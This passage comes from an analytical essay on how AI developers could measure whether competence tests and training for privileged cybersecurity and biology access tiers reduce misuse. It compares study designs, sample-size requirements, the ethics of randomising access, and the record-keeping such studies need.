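AI developers appear to have no equivalent of a credit bureau. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies about some of the operations it disrupts, but this covers attackers it has caught, not everyone it has refused. A bureau for AI misuse would also have to be very careful to avoid mistakes, since one wrongful report could lead every developer to refuse an honest tester.

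### Following refused applicants on the general model

Applicants Anthropic refuses can still use its general models, so the company sees some of what they do.

This could reveal people who clearly mean harm, such as a refused applicant who asks a public model to help extort a hospital. It could also show whether the careless tester keeps scanning strangers' machines with the public model. Such incidents are part of Y(0, *k*), the misuse that occurs without access to the tier, and a developer should subtract them from the benefit of refusing people.

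Refused applicants' use of the general model cannot show what they would have done with fewer restrictions. The general model may block work such as validating exploits or penetration testing, so a refused applicant may look harmless only because the model stopped him. An honest applicant may look suspicious because she keeps asking for help with legitimate tests and getting blocked. Opportunistic misuse may not show up at all, since a consultant, for example, might never think of breaking into his client's mail server if he didn't have a model that would help.

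The developer also can't see what refused applicants do elsewhere. Suppose the 2,600 people who failed Test A would have caused 98 incidents in the tier, and the developer finds that they caused 5 with its general model. If they use no other model, the share of incidents that happen anyway, *s*, is about 5%. If they caused the other 93 with an open-weight model, *s* is 100%. The developer's records would be the same in both cases. The people most determined to do harm are presumably the most likely to switch to another model, since the developer now has their names.

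Some refused applicants may remain the developer's customers and still be hard to follow. Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and developer account as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A researcher who follows only the account used to apply could miss what the applicant does with the other.

Records from before people applied are probably more useful. At that point, those who later passed and those who later failed were using the same public models under the same safeguards. If those who later failed had attempted more misuse, the test does identify riskier people to some extent. This comparison doesn't require giving anyone special access. But attempts on a public model with safeguards are only a rough guide to how people would behave with special access, and the comparison leaves out anyone who opened an account just to apply.

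### Claims that go no further than the measurement

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how to keep a claim within the limits of the evidence. The study tested six combinations of AI models and added filters on biology questions. It compared how often each combination intervened, by warning, redacting or refusing, on potentially dangerous questions and on harmless ones about the same topic. Two of the six passed the main test.

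Without a filter, Claude Opus, the model in both combinations, refused dangerous questions more often than harmless ones by 55.3 percentage points. Adding a filter reduced that margin by 4.3 points in one combination and left it unchanged in the other, but a simple report would have credited the filters with the margin. A developer could make the same mistake by crediting a competence test with preventing misuse that its safeguards had blocked.

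Both combinations still told the two kinds of question apart on 104 new pairs, but they intervened on too many harmless questions to meet a limit of 20%. Mahato also tried using other models to check whether dangerous information remained in the answers, but none was reliable enough. The study states the strongest claim each result can support. Mahato does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk, because the study did not measure any real-world outcome.

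If a developer's classifier flags fewer people after the developer introduces a test, the developer can claim only that flags have fallen. If reviewers who don't know who took the test also confirm fewer violations, it can claim that detected misuse in the tier has fallen. It could not yet claim that the test caused the drop. It also could not claim that total misuse had fallen, since refused applicants may have gone elsewhere.

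## Study designs that separate competence from selection

To show that a test reduced misuse, a developer needs two groups that differ in one known way. The developer can isolate the effect of learning by comparing people with the same access but different training, and the effect of access by comparing equally competent people with different access.

### Training some members before others

The simplest design is to randomly assign existing members of a tier to take a course now or in a year, so that nobody misses out permanently. Everyone keeps their access whatever they score, so a difference in misuse between the two groups after a year is the effect of learning among members.

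This design works only if the lessons don't reach the people still waiting. Testers in the same firm talk to each other, so the developer should assign whole firms rather than individuals. It should also give the waiting group unrelated training of the same length, as researchers planned for the second trial of hazard training for new drivers. Without that training, a course may seem to teach people something when it has only reminded them that the developer is watching.

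The developer has to count each person in the group they were assigned to, even if they never finish the course. Suppose the course lowers misuse by a quarter among those who finish it, but only 60% do. The whole group's rate then falls by 15%, and the study needs almost three times as many people to detect the change as it would if everyone finished.

A trial among members may also underestimate a course's effect on applicants, because a test may already have kept out most of the careless people the course could help.

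The developer can instead randomise the content of the course. One version might spend more time on permission and the other more on exploit techniques. This would be like the change to the Series 66, except that the developer would assign versions at random rather than by date. Only people who already have access should take part, since a different mix of questions could otherwise change who gets in.

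OpenAI may soon have a good opportunity for such a trial. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about cyber threats among American state and local bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training for an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders, and OpenAI hopes to expand it. If OpenAI drew lots to decide who joined first, those still waiting would lack both access and training, so the comparison would mix the two effects. To measure learning, OpenAI would have to give everyone access at once and stagger only the training. It would also have to add lessons on permission, because the announced training covers checking flaws, ranking them and getting them fixed.

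### Recording scores without using them

A developer can find out whether a test identifies risky people by giving it to every applicant and ignoring the scores when deciding whom to admit. Anthropic's Defense Access, for example, has no competence test. The company could ask new members to take one, hide the scores from the staff who monitor accounts, and admit everyone who meets the existing requirements. A year later, it could compare misuse among members who scored below a possible pass mark with misuse among those who scored above it.

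Low scorers in this design still get access, so the developer can see how they behave, which it can't do when it refuses them. The comparison measures selection, meaning how much misuse a pass mark would have kept out of the tier. It doesn't show whether anyone learned anything, because everyone took the test.

This design may also need fewer people than a trial of training. Suppose 5,000 members take the test and 50 of them misuse the model within a year, including 30 of the 1,500 who scored below a possible pass mark. The misuse rate would be 2% for low scorers and 0.57% for high scorers, and a study of this size would have about a 96% chance of detecting such a large difference. The developer would also learn that the pass mark would have refused 50 people for every misuser it kept out. If low scorers were only one and a half times as likely to misuse the model as high scorers, the chance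 of detecting the difference would drop to roughly a quarter.

People may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. An expert who rushes through it will look incompetent, so the developer should record how long each person takes. The developer should also check whether the score adds anything to what it already knows about the person, since the bar exam seemed to add little once researchers knew a lawyer's grades and law school.

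The results may not carry over to a more dangerous tier. A score that predicts accidental scans in Defense Access might not predict break-ins in Red Team Access, where people have different jobs and more powerful tools.

### Announcing a test and then waiving it

Some people never apply because they hear there is an exam. They may be criminals who expect to fail, or busy professionals who don't want to spend the time. Neither of the designs above can detect this effect, because both start with people who have already joined.

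Lenders have a similar problem. Borrowers who pay high interest rates may default more often because high rates attract riskier people, or because high payments give any borrower less reason to repay. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the two effects with the help of a large South African lender that typically charged about 200% annual interest.

A lender sent letters to 57,533 former clients, each offering a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25% a month and the client's normal rate, which was 7.75% to 11.75%. Of these clients, 5,028 applied, and loan officers approved 4,348 of them without knowing their final rates. After approval, a computer revealed the rate on the contract, which for 41% was lower than the one in the letter. Finally, 47% learned that they would keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

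| Borrowers compared | What was the same | What a difference in default shows |
|---|---|---|
| High rate in the letter against low rate in the letter, all with a low rate on the contract | The terms of the loan | Whom each offer attracted |
| High rate on the contract against low rate on the contract, all with a high rate in the letter | The offer they accepted | How the terms changed their behaviour |
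| Promise of cheap future loans against no promise | The offer and the current loan | How having something to lose changed their behaviour |

The promise of cheap future loans had the clearest effect, with defaults 13% to 21% below the average. Borrowers offered higher rates in the letter defaulted slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence on the contract rate was also weak. In this market, the prospect of losing cheap future loans seems to have mattered more than which offer had attracted the borrowers.

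Selection might matter more among new customers. Everyone in the experiment had repaid the lender before, so the sample already excluded many of the lender's worst customers. Karlan and Zinman tried to include new customers, but 3,000 letters to names on a purchased list produced only one borrower.

An AI developer could copy the method with a new course and exam. It would randomly invite some people to a tier that requires the exam and others to the same tier without the exam. It would then waive the exam for a random half of those who applied despite the requirement. Everyone would get access, whatever they scored. The rates below are invented.

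| Invitation | After applying | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| No exam | No exam | 2.0% |
| Exam required | Exam waived | 1.4% |
| Exam required | Course and exam taken | 1.0% |

People in the first two rows got the same treatment but responded to different invitations, so the announcement accounts for the 0.6 percentage point difference between them. People in the last two rows responded to the same invitation, so the course accounts for the 0.4 point difference between those rows. If the developer refused people who failed, the rate in the last row would reflect both what people learned and who was excluded. The developer would then have to compare total incidents among everyone who applied, including those it refused.

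The waiver has to come as a surprise to applicants. Karlan and Zinman could check that their rates were a surprise, because clients' decisions to apply were unrelated to the rates they hadn't yet seen. Security testers might discuss the waiver in an online forum within days, so the developer could probably run the study only once, and briefly. The developer would also have to tie each random draw to a verified identity, or a gang could keep applying until it got a waiver.

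The developer must also waive the exam before people start studying for it. The design therefore suits a new course much better than an established qualification, whose holders have already learned the material.

### People just above and just below the pass mark

Someone who scores 69 on an exam is almost as competent as someone who scores 70, but if the pass mark is 70, only the second person gets access. A *regression discontinuity* design compares people just above and just below a threshold like this.

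People who just pass a competence test and people who just fail it are nearly equal in competence, so a difference in misuse between them can't be due to competence. It shows the effect of access on people near the pass mark. If a developer found less harm among those who had just failed, that would be evidence that refusing them access prevents misuse, but not that the test makes anyone more careful.

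The developer would have to count misuse outside the restricted tier as well as inside it. Applicants who narrowly failed the test can't misuse a tier they can't access, so counting only the incidents inside it will always make refusing them appear to reduce misuse.

The design assumes that people can't choose which side of the pass mark they land on and that nothing else changes at that mark. If the pass mark is 70, an examiner who raises a likeable candidate's score from 69 to 70 would break the first assumption, and unusually many scores of exactly 70 would be a warning sign. An employer that promotes everyone who passes would break the second.

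The OSCP, a security certificate that Anthropic accepts, shows some of the difficulties of comparing people who barely pass an exam with people who barely fail. OffSec (2021), the company behind it, described a version with a pass mark of 70 out of 100. Candidates break into three separate machines worth 20 points each and a network of three machines worth 40. Each separate machine has two steps. If each step is worth 10 points, the closest fail is 60. Someone who scored 70 completed a whole step more than someone who scored 60, so the two are not quite equally skilled.

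Many people who fail try again. OffSec's *What is the Exam Retake Policy* requires them to wait four weeks after the first failure, eight after the second and twelve after each later one. OffSec says that the exam bought on its own includes two attempts, both valid for 120 days. In SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a tester describes passing on the third attempt, after rewriting notes and practising the part that had gone badly.

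Someone who fails the test at first may learn something and pass on a retake. Researchers should therefore group people by their first score. Grouping by the last score would put people who kept trying until they passed above the mark and leave those who gave up below it, and persistence may well be related to misuse. However, if 70% of those who narrowly fail at first gain access within the year, the groups differ in access by only 30 percentage points, and the study needs about eleven times as many people as it would without retakes.

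Researchers can use a threshold to measure a learning effect if it determines who gets training rather than who gets access. For example, the developer could admit everyone but require those who score below 70 to take a course on permission. People who score 69 and 70 would have the same access and almost the same competence beforehand, but only those who score 69 would take the course. Comparing the two groups would measure the course's effect on people near the threshold, but not on the lowest scorers, who might need it most.

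### Strict and lenient reviewers

When people rather than scores decide who gets access, two applicants with the same documents might get different answers because one happened to get a stricter reviewer. Anthropic's reviewers presumably have some discretion, since the company tells Red Team applicants that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval.

A researcher would compare all the applicants who went to strict reviewers with all those who went to lenient ones, whatever the decision. Suppose lenient reviewers admit 70% of their applicants and strict reviewers 50%. Over the next year, 1.2% of the lenient reviewers' applicants cause an incident, in the tier or elsewhere, compared with 0.9% of the strict reviewers' applicants. The effect of access is

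(1.2% − 0.9%) / (70% − 50%) = 1.5%.

So admitting 1,000 more borderline applicants would lead to about 15 more incidents. The figure doesn't apply to applicants whom every reviewer would admit or every reviewer would refuse. Like the comparison around a pass mark, it measures the effect of access, not the effect of competence.

This requires the developer to assign applications to reviewers at random. If difficult cases go to senior staff, who are also stricter, then strict and lenient reviewers see different kinds of applicants. Strict reviewers also must not affect applicants in ways other than the admission decision, such as by sending a stern warning about scope with the approval. And they must be stricter with every kind of applicant. If one reviewer distrusts small firms and another distrusts freelancers, they may admit the same share of applicants but different people.

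Reapplications cause the same problem as retakes. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply again a week later and may get a more lenient reviewer, so researchers should use the first reviewer assigned. A refused Red Team applicant may also have Defense Access, and the study would then compare two tiers of access rather than access with no access. The design relies on some reviewers being more lenient than others, so it won't work where an automated identity check makes the decision.

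### Changes in a test's content or timing

A developer can also compare people before and after it changes a test. The study of the Series 66 used a change in exam content, and Rozema used the introduction of the bar exam. A change in content can reveal a learning effect if it doesn't also change who passes. The effect of a new requirement combines learning, exclusion and changes in who applies, and misuse inside the tier reflects only part of that effect.

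On 1 November 2024, OffSec introduced a new version of the OSCP exam's network section, in which candidates start with an ordinary user's account, and abolished bonus points, of which a candidate could earn up to 10. A researcher could compare testers who passed shortly before the change with testers at the same firm who passed shortly after it.

However, the result would provide little evidence about training in authorisation, because none of the exam's weighted parts covers it. OffSec weights the exam 33% for documenting findings, 26% for the network section, 18% for gaining higher privileges, 12% for identifying vulnerabilities and 11% for exploiting systems. The change also affected who passed, not only what they studied, since someone with 60 points and a full bonus would have passed before it and failed after it.

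According to OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP Plus*, successful candidates now receive a second certificate, which expires after three years. Late 2027, when the first of these expire, may not be another useful date for a study, because their holders keep the original OSCP for life. That is the certificate on Anthropic's list, so their access needn't change.

The AI programmes have changed too often for a simple comparison. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers and a new model. It required hardware security keys for individual accounts from 1 September and planned better monitoring within weeks. If misuse fell that autumn, any of these changes could have been the reason. On 6 October, Anthropic launched three tiers with new models, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project's organisations would move to the Specialized Access tier. Because that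 tier started with hand-picked members, their early record may not resemble that of later applicants.

A developer that wants to learn from a new test should introduce it in stages and separately from other changes. For example, it could randomly divide the member firms into three groups and start the course in January for the first, in July for the second and the following January for the third. New models and rules would then affect all the groups at the same time, but the course would reach each group at a different time.

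Researchers should always compare firms that have taken the course with firms that haven't started it yet. If the course's effect wears off, misuse will rise again among the firms that took it in January, and using them as the comparison for the July group would overstate the course's effect.

Developers already release some models in stages. According to Johnson, GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. If OpenAI chose the customers it trusted most, a low misuse rate among them would be weak evidence of how the model would affect misuse by other customers. A lottery among equally qualified customers would be better, though it would measure the effect of access to a stronger model rather than the effect of a competence test.

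### How many users a study needs

Serious misuse is rare, so even a well-designed trial may be too small. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the share of untrained users who misuse the model and *p*₂ is the share of trained users who do. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

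If 1% of users misuse the model and a course lowers this by a quarter, to 0.75%, the first term is about 7.85, the second 0.0173 and the last 0.00000625. The study would then need about 21,800 users per group. The Series 66 study found an effect of roughly this size.

| Misuse without the course | Misuse with the course | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 3.75% | 4,200 |
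| 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.075% | 220,000 |

The formula assumes that users are independent of each other. But people in the same organisation share a boss, clients and habits, so the tenth tester from a firm provides less new information than the first. If the developer assigns whole organisations to the course, it has to multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of users per organisation. *ρ* measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all behave the same. Nobody appears to have published a value for misuse of AI models. The next table assumes 0.05 and a misuse rate of 1%.

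| Users per organisation | Multiplier | Users needed per group | Organisations needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21,800 | 21,800 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 42,500 | 2,100 |
| 75 | 4.7 | 102,000 | 1,400 |

A trial would need about 2,800 organisations in total if each had 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The programme has probably grown since, but it would still have to be very large for a trial to detect a fall of a quarter.

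Suppose the study had 6,000 users, 3,000 in each group. If 1% of untrained users misused the model, that would be about 30 people, compared with 22 or 23 in the trained group. Even if colleagues were no more alike than strangers, the study would have only an 18% chance of detecting this difference. To have an 80% chance, the course would have to lower misuse by about 60%.

A positive result from such a small study would also be misleading. The difference would reach statistical significance only if misuse appeared to fall by at least 47%, almost twice the true effect. A developer that published only its positive results would therefore greatly exaggerate its course's effect. It should publish the range of effects consistent with the data, whatever the result.

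Following people for three years turns a yearly rate of 1% into a cumulative rate of roughly 3%, which reduces the required sample to about 7,100 users per group. This assumes the lessons last three years, and by then the models and their safeguards will be quite different.

### Combining developers' data or counting milder violations

At a misuse rate of 1%, a trial needs 43,600 users, so it would take eight developers with 6,000 users each in their tiers. They would have to use the same course and the same definition of harm. Each would also need its own trained and untrained groups, and researchers would combine the differences in misuse between those groups rather than the raw totals. If one developer trained nearly all its users and another trained hardly any, the combined totals would mostly reflect differences between the two companies.

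Developers may not want to show each other their customers' records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to companies' non-public information to check the companies' safety claims. Such an auditor could run the same analysis inside each company and take away only the number of users and misusers in each group. This would protect most customers' privacy, though someone might still be identifiable if a group had only one misuser.

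A developer with too few users could also study something more common than serious misuse. If 10% of testers include an unauthorised address in a scan at least once a year, 2,000 users per group are enough to detect a fall to 7.5%. This measure suits a course on permission, which is supposed to prevent unauthorised scans.

A fall in accidents can hide a rise in deliberate attacks, so this measure is a poor substitute for measuring attacks directly. Suppose a course that reduces accidents also doubles the share of users who commit a serious attack, from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 2,000 users per group, the developer would expect two serious attackers without the course and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting that doubling would take about 23,500 users per group.

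Test scores are an even weaker substitute, since they didn't predict who crashed in the Californian trial with new drivers.

A realistic exercise might be more useful. The developer could hire users for a practice job on its own machines and add two addresses to the target list that the contract doesn't cover. If 20% of untrained users would scan those addresses and a course lowered this to 15%, about 900 users per group would be enough to detect the difference. No stranger's machine would be at risk. But people may be more careful when they suspect a test, and the exercise wouldn't show what an angry consultant does when he thinks nobody is looking.

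### When admitting people at random is wrong

Admitting some refused applicants at random is the most direct way to learn what they would do with access. A bank can do this with loans because it mainly loses its own money when a borrower defaults. But if a developer gives a risky applicant a model that writes exploits, the harm may fall on a third party, such as a hospital, that never agreed to take part.

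In the example with 10,000 applicants, a trial that admitted half of those who failed Test A would cause about 49 incidents, or fewer if some would have happened anyway. That might be acceptable if all the incidents were harmless scans, but a developer can't know this in advance. It should not admit failed applicants at random to Red Team Access, Specialized Access or a biology tier with reduced safeguards, however useful the results would be.

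Such a trial could be acceptable in a tier that offers little dangerous capability beyond that of the public models. The developer should still refuse anyone with a false identity or signs of malicious intent, monitor everyone closely, and decide beforehand how much harm would end the trial. It should also ask outside reviewers to check the plan, because the developer has a commercial interest in admitting more customers.

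For the most dangerous tiers, a developer can randomise training among people it has already approved. It can also study its past decisions on applicants near a pass mark, or compare past decisions by different reviewers, without admitting anyone new. These methods leave out the applicants whom every reviewer refused, who may be the most dangerous, so the developer will have to accept not knowing how they would have behaved.

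Refusing people at random also has a drawback. A water utility that loses a lottery may leave a flaw unfixed for another year. A lottery is easier to justify when a programme can't admit everyone at once and somebody has to wait anyway.

### Records to keep from the start

These designs require little technology, but most of them require records that a developer may not think to keep. For example, Anthropic asks applicants to prove their certificates with sources such as a certification directory or the issuer's page, but a certificate doesn't show how many times someone failed before passing. Issuers may have that information. OffSec counts a candidate's failed attempts across subscriptions, so a developer could ask applicants for permission to request that count.

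A developer should keep the following for every applicant, including those it refuses and those who withdraw:

- every attempt at a test, including failed ones, with its date, the version of the test and the time taken
- the score on each section, especially any section on permission, and the pass mark at the time
- the type of evidence the applicant offered for skill, identity, affiliation and security practice, and which items the reviewer relied on
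- the first reviewer, how the application reached that reviewer, the decision and the reason
- later applications, linked to the earlier ones even if they come from another account
- any random assignment, and whether the person did what it called for
- the user's organisation and role, since many users in a tier never took the test themselves
- dates of access, and which models, safeguards and monitoring applied at each point
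- confirmed misuse inside and outside the tier, including misuse before the application, sorted by severity and intent

The dates matter because a later rule change may be useful for a study, but only if the developer can still tell which rules applied to whom.

These records are sensitive, and people will worry about how else a company might use them. Some users who complained about OpenAI's plans for Daybreak Blue data feared that OpenAI would train models that competed with their businesses, according to Johnson. A developer should tell applicants about the research when they apply and keep the records out of model training. It should also replace names with codes and store the key separately, so that a thief who steals the research file can't easily see who failed an exam.

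### Which design measures which effect

| Design | Who is compared | What it measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training or test content | Approved users with and without the course, or with different versions | Learning effect among current members | Colleagues share lessons; members were careful already |
| Scores recorded but not used | Low and high scorers who all have access | Selection, and how much misuse a pass mark would keep out of the tier | People don't try; a low-risk tier differs from a dangerous one |
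| Test announced, then waived at random | People invited with and without a test; then applicants who take it and applicants who don't | Whom the test attracts, separately from its learning effect | News of the waiver spreads; people have already studied |
| Just above and just below the pass mark | People with nearly equal scores, only some of whom get in | Effect of access on borderline applicants, not of competence | Retakes; misuse elsewhere goes unseen |
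| The same threshold used to assign a course | People with nearly equal scores and equal access, only some of whom take the course | Learning effect near the threshold | Few people score close to it |
| Strict and lenient reviewers | All applicants sent to each kind of reviewer | Effect of access on applicants whose result depends on the reviewer | Assignment isn't random; people reapply |
| Change in test content | People who passed before and after the change | Learning effect, if the same kinds of people pass | The change also affects who passes |
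| Staggered introduction of a course | Firms that have started and firms that haven't | Learning effect, if the course doesn't decide access | Other changes coincide; the lessons wear off |
| Staggered introduction of a test requirement | Applicants, including those refused, before and after it reaches their group | Policy effect, if the count includes misuse elsewhere | People rush to apply early; misuse elsewhere goes unseen |
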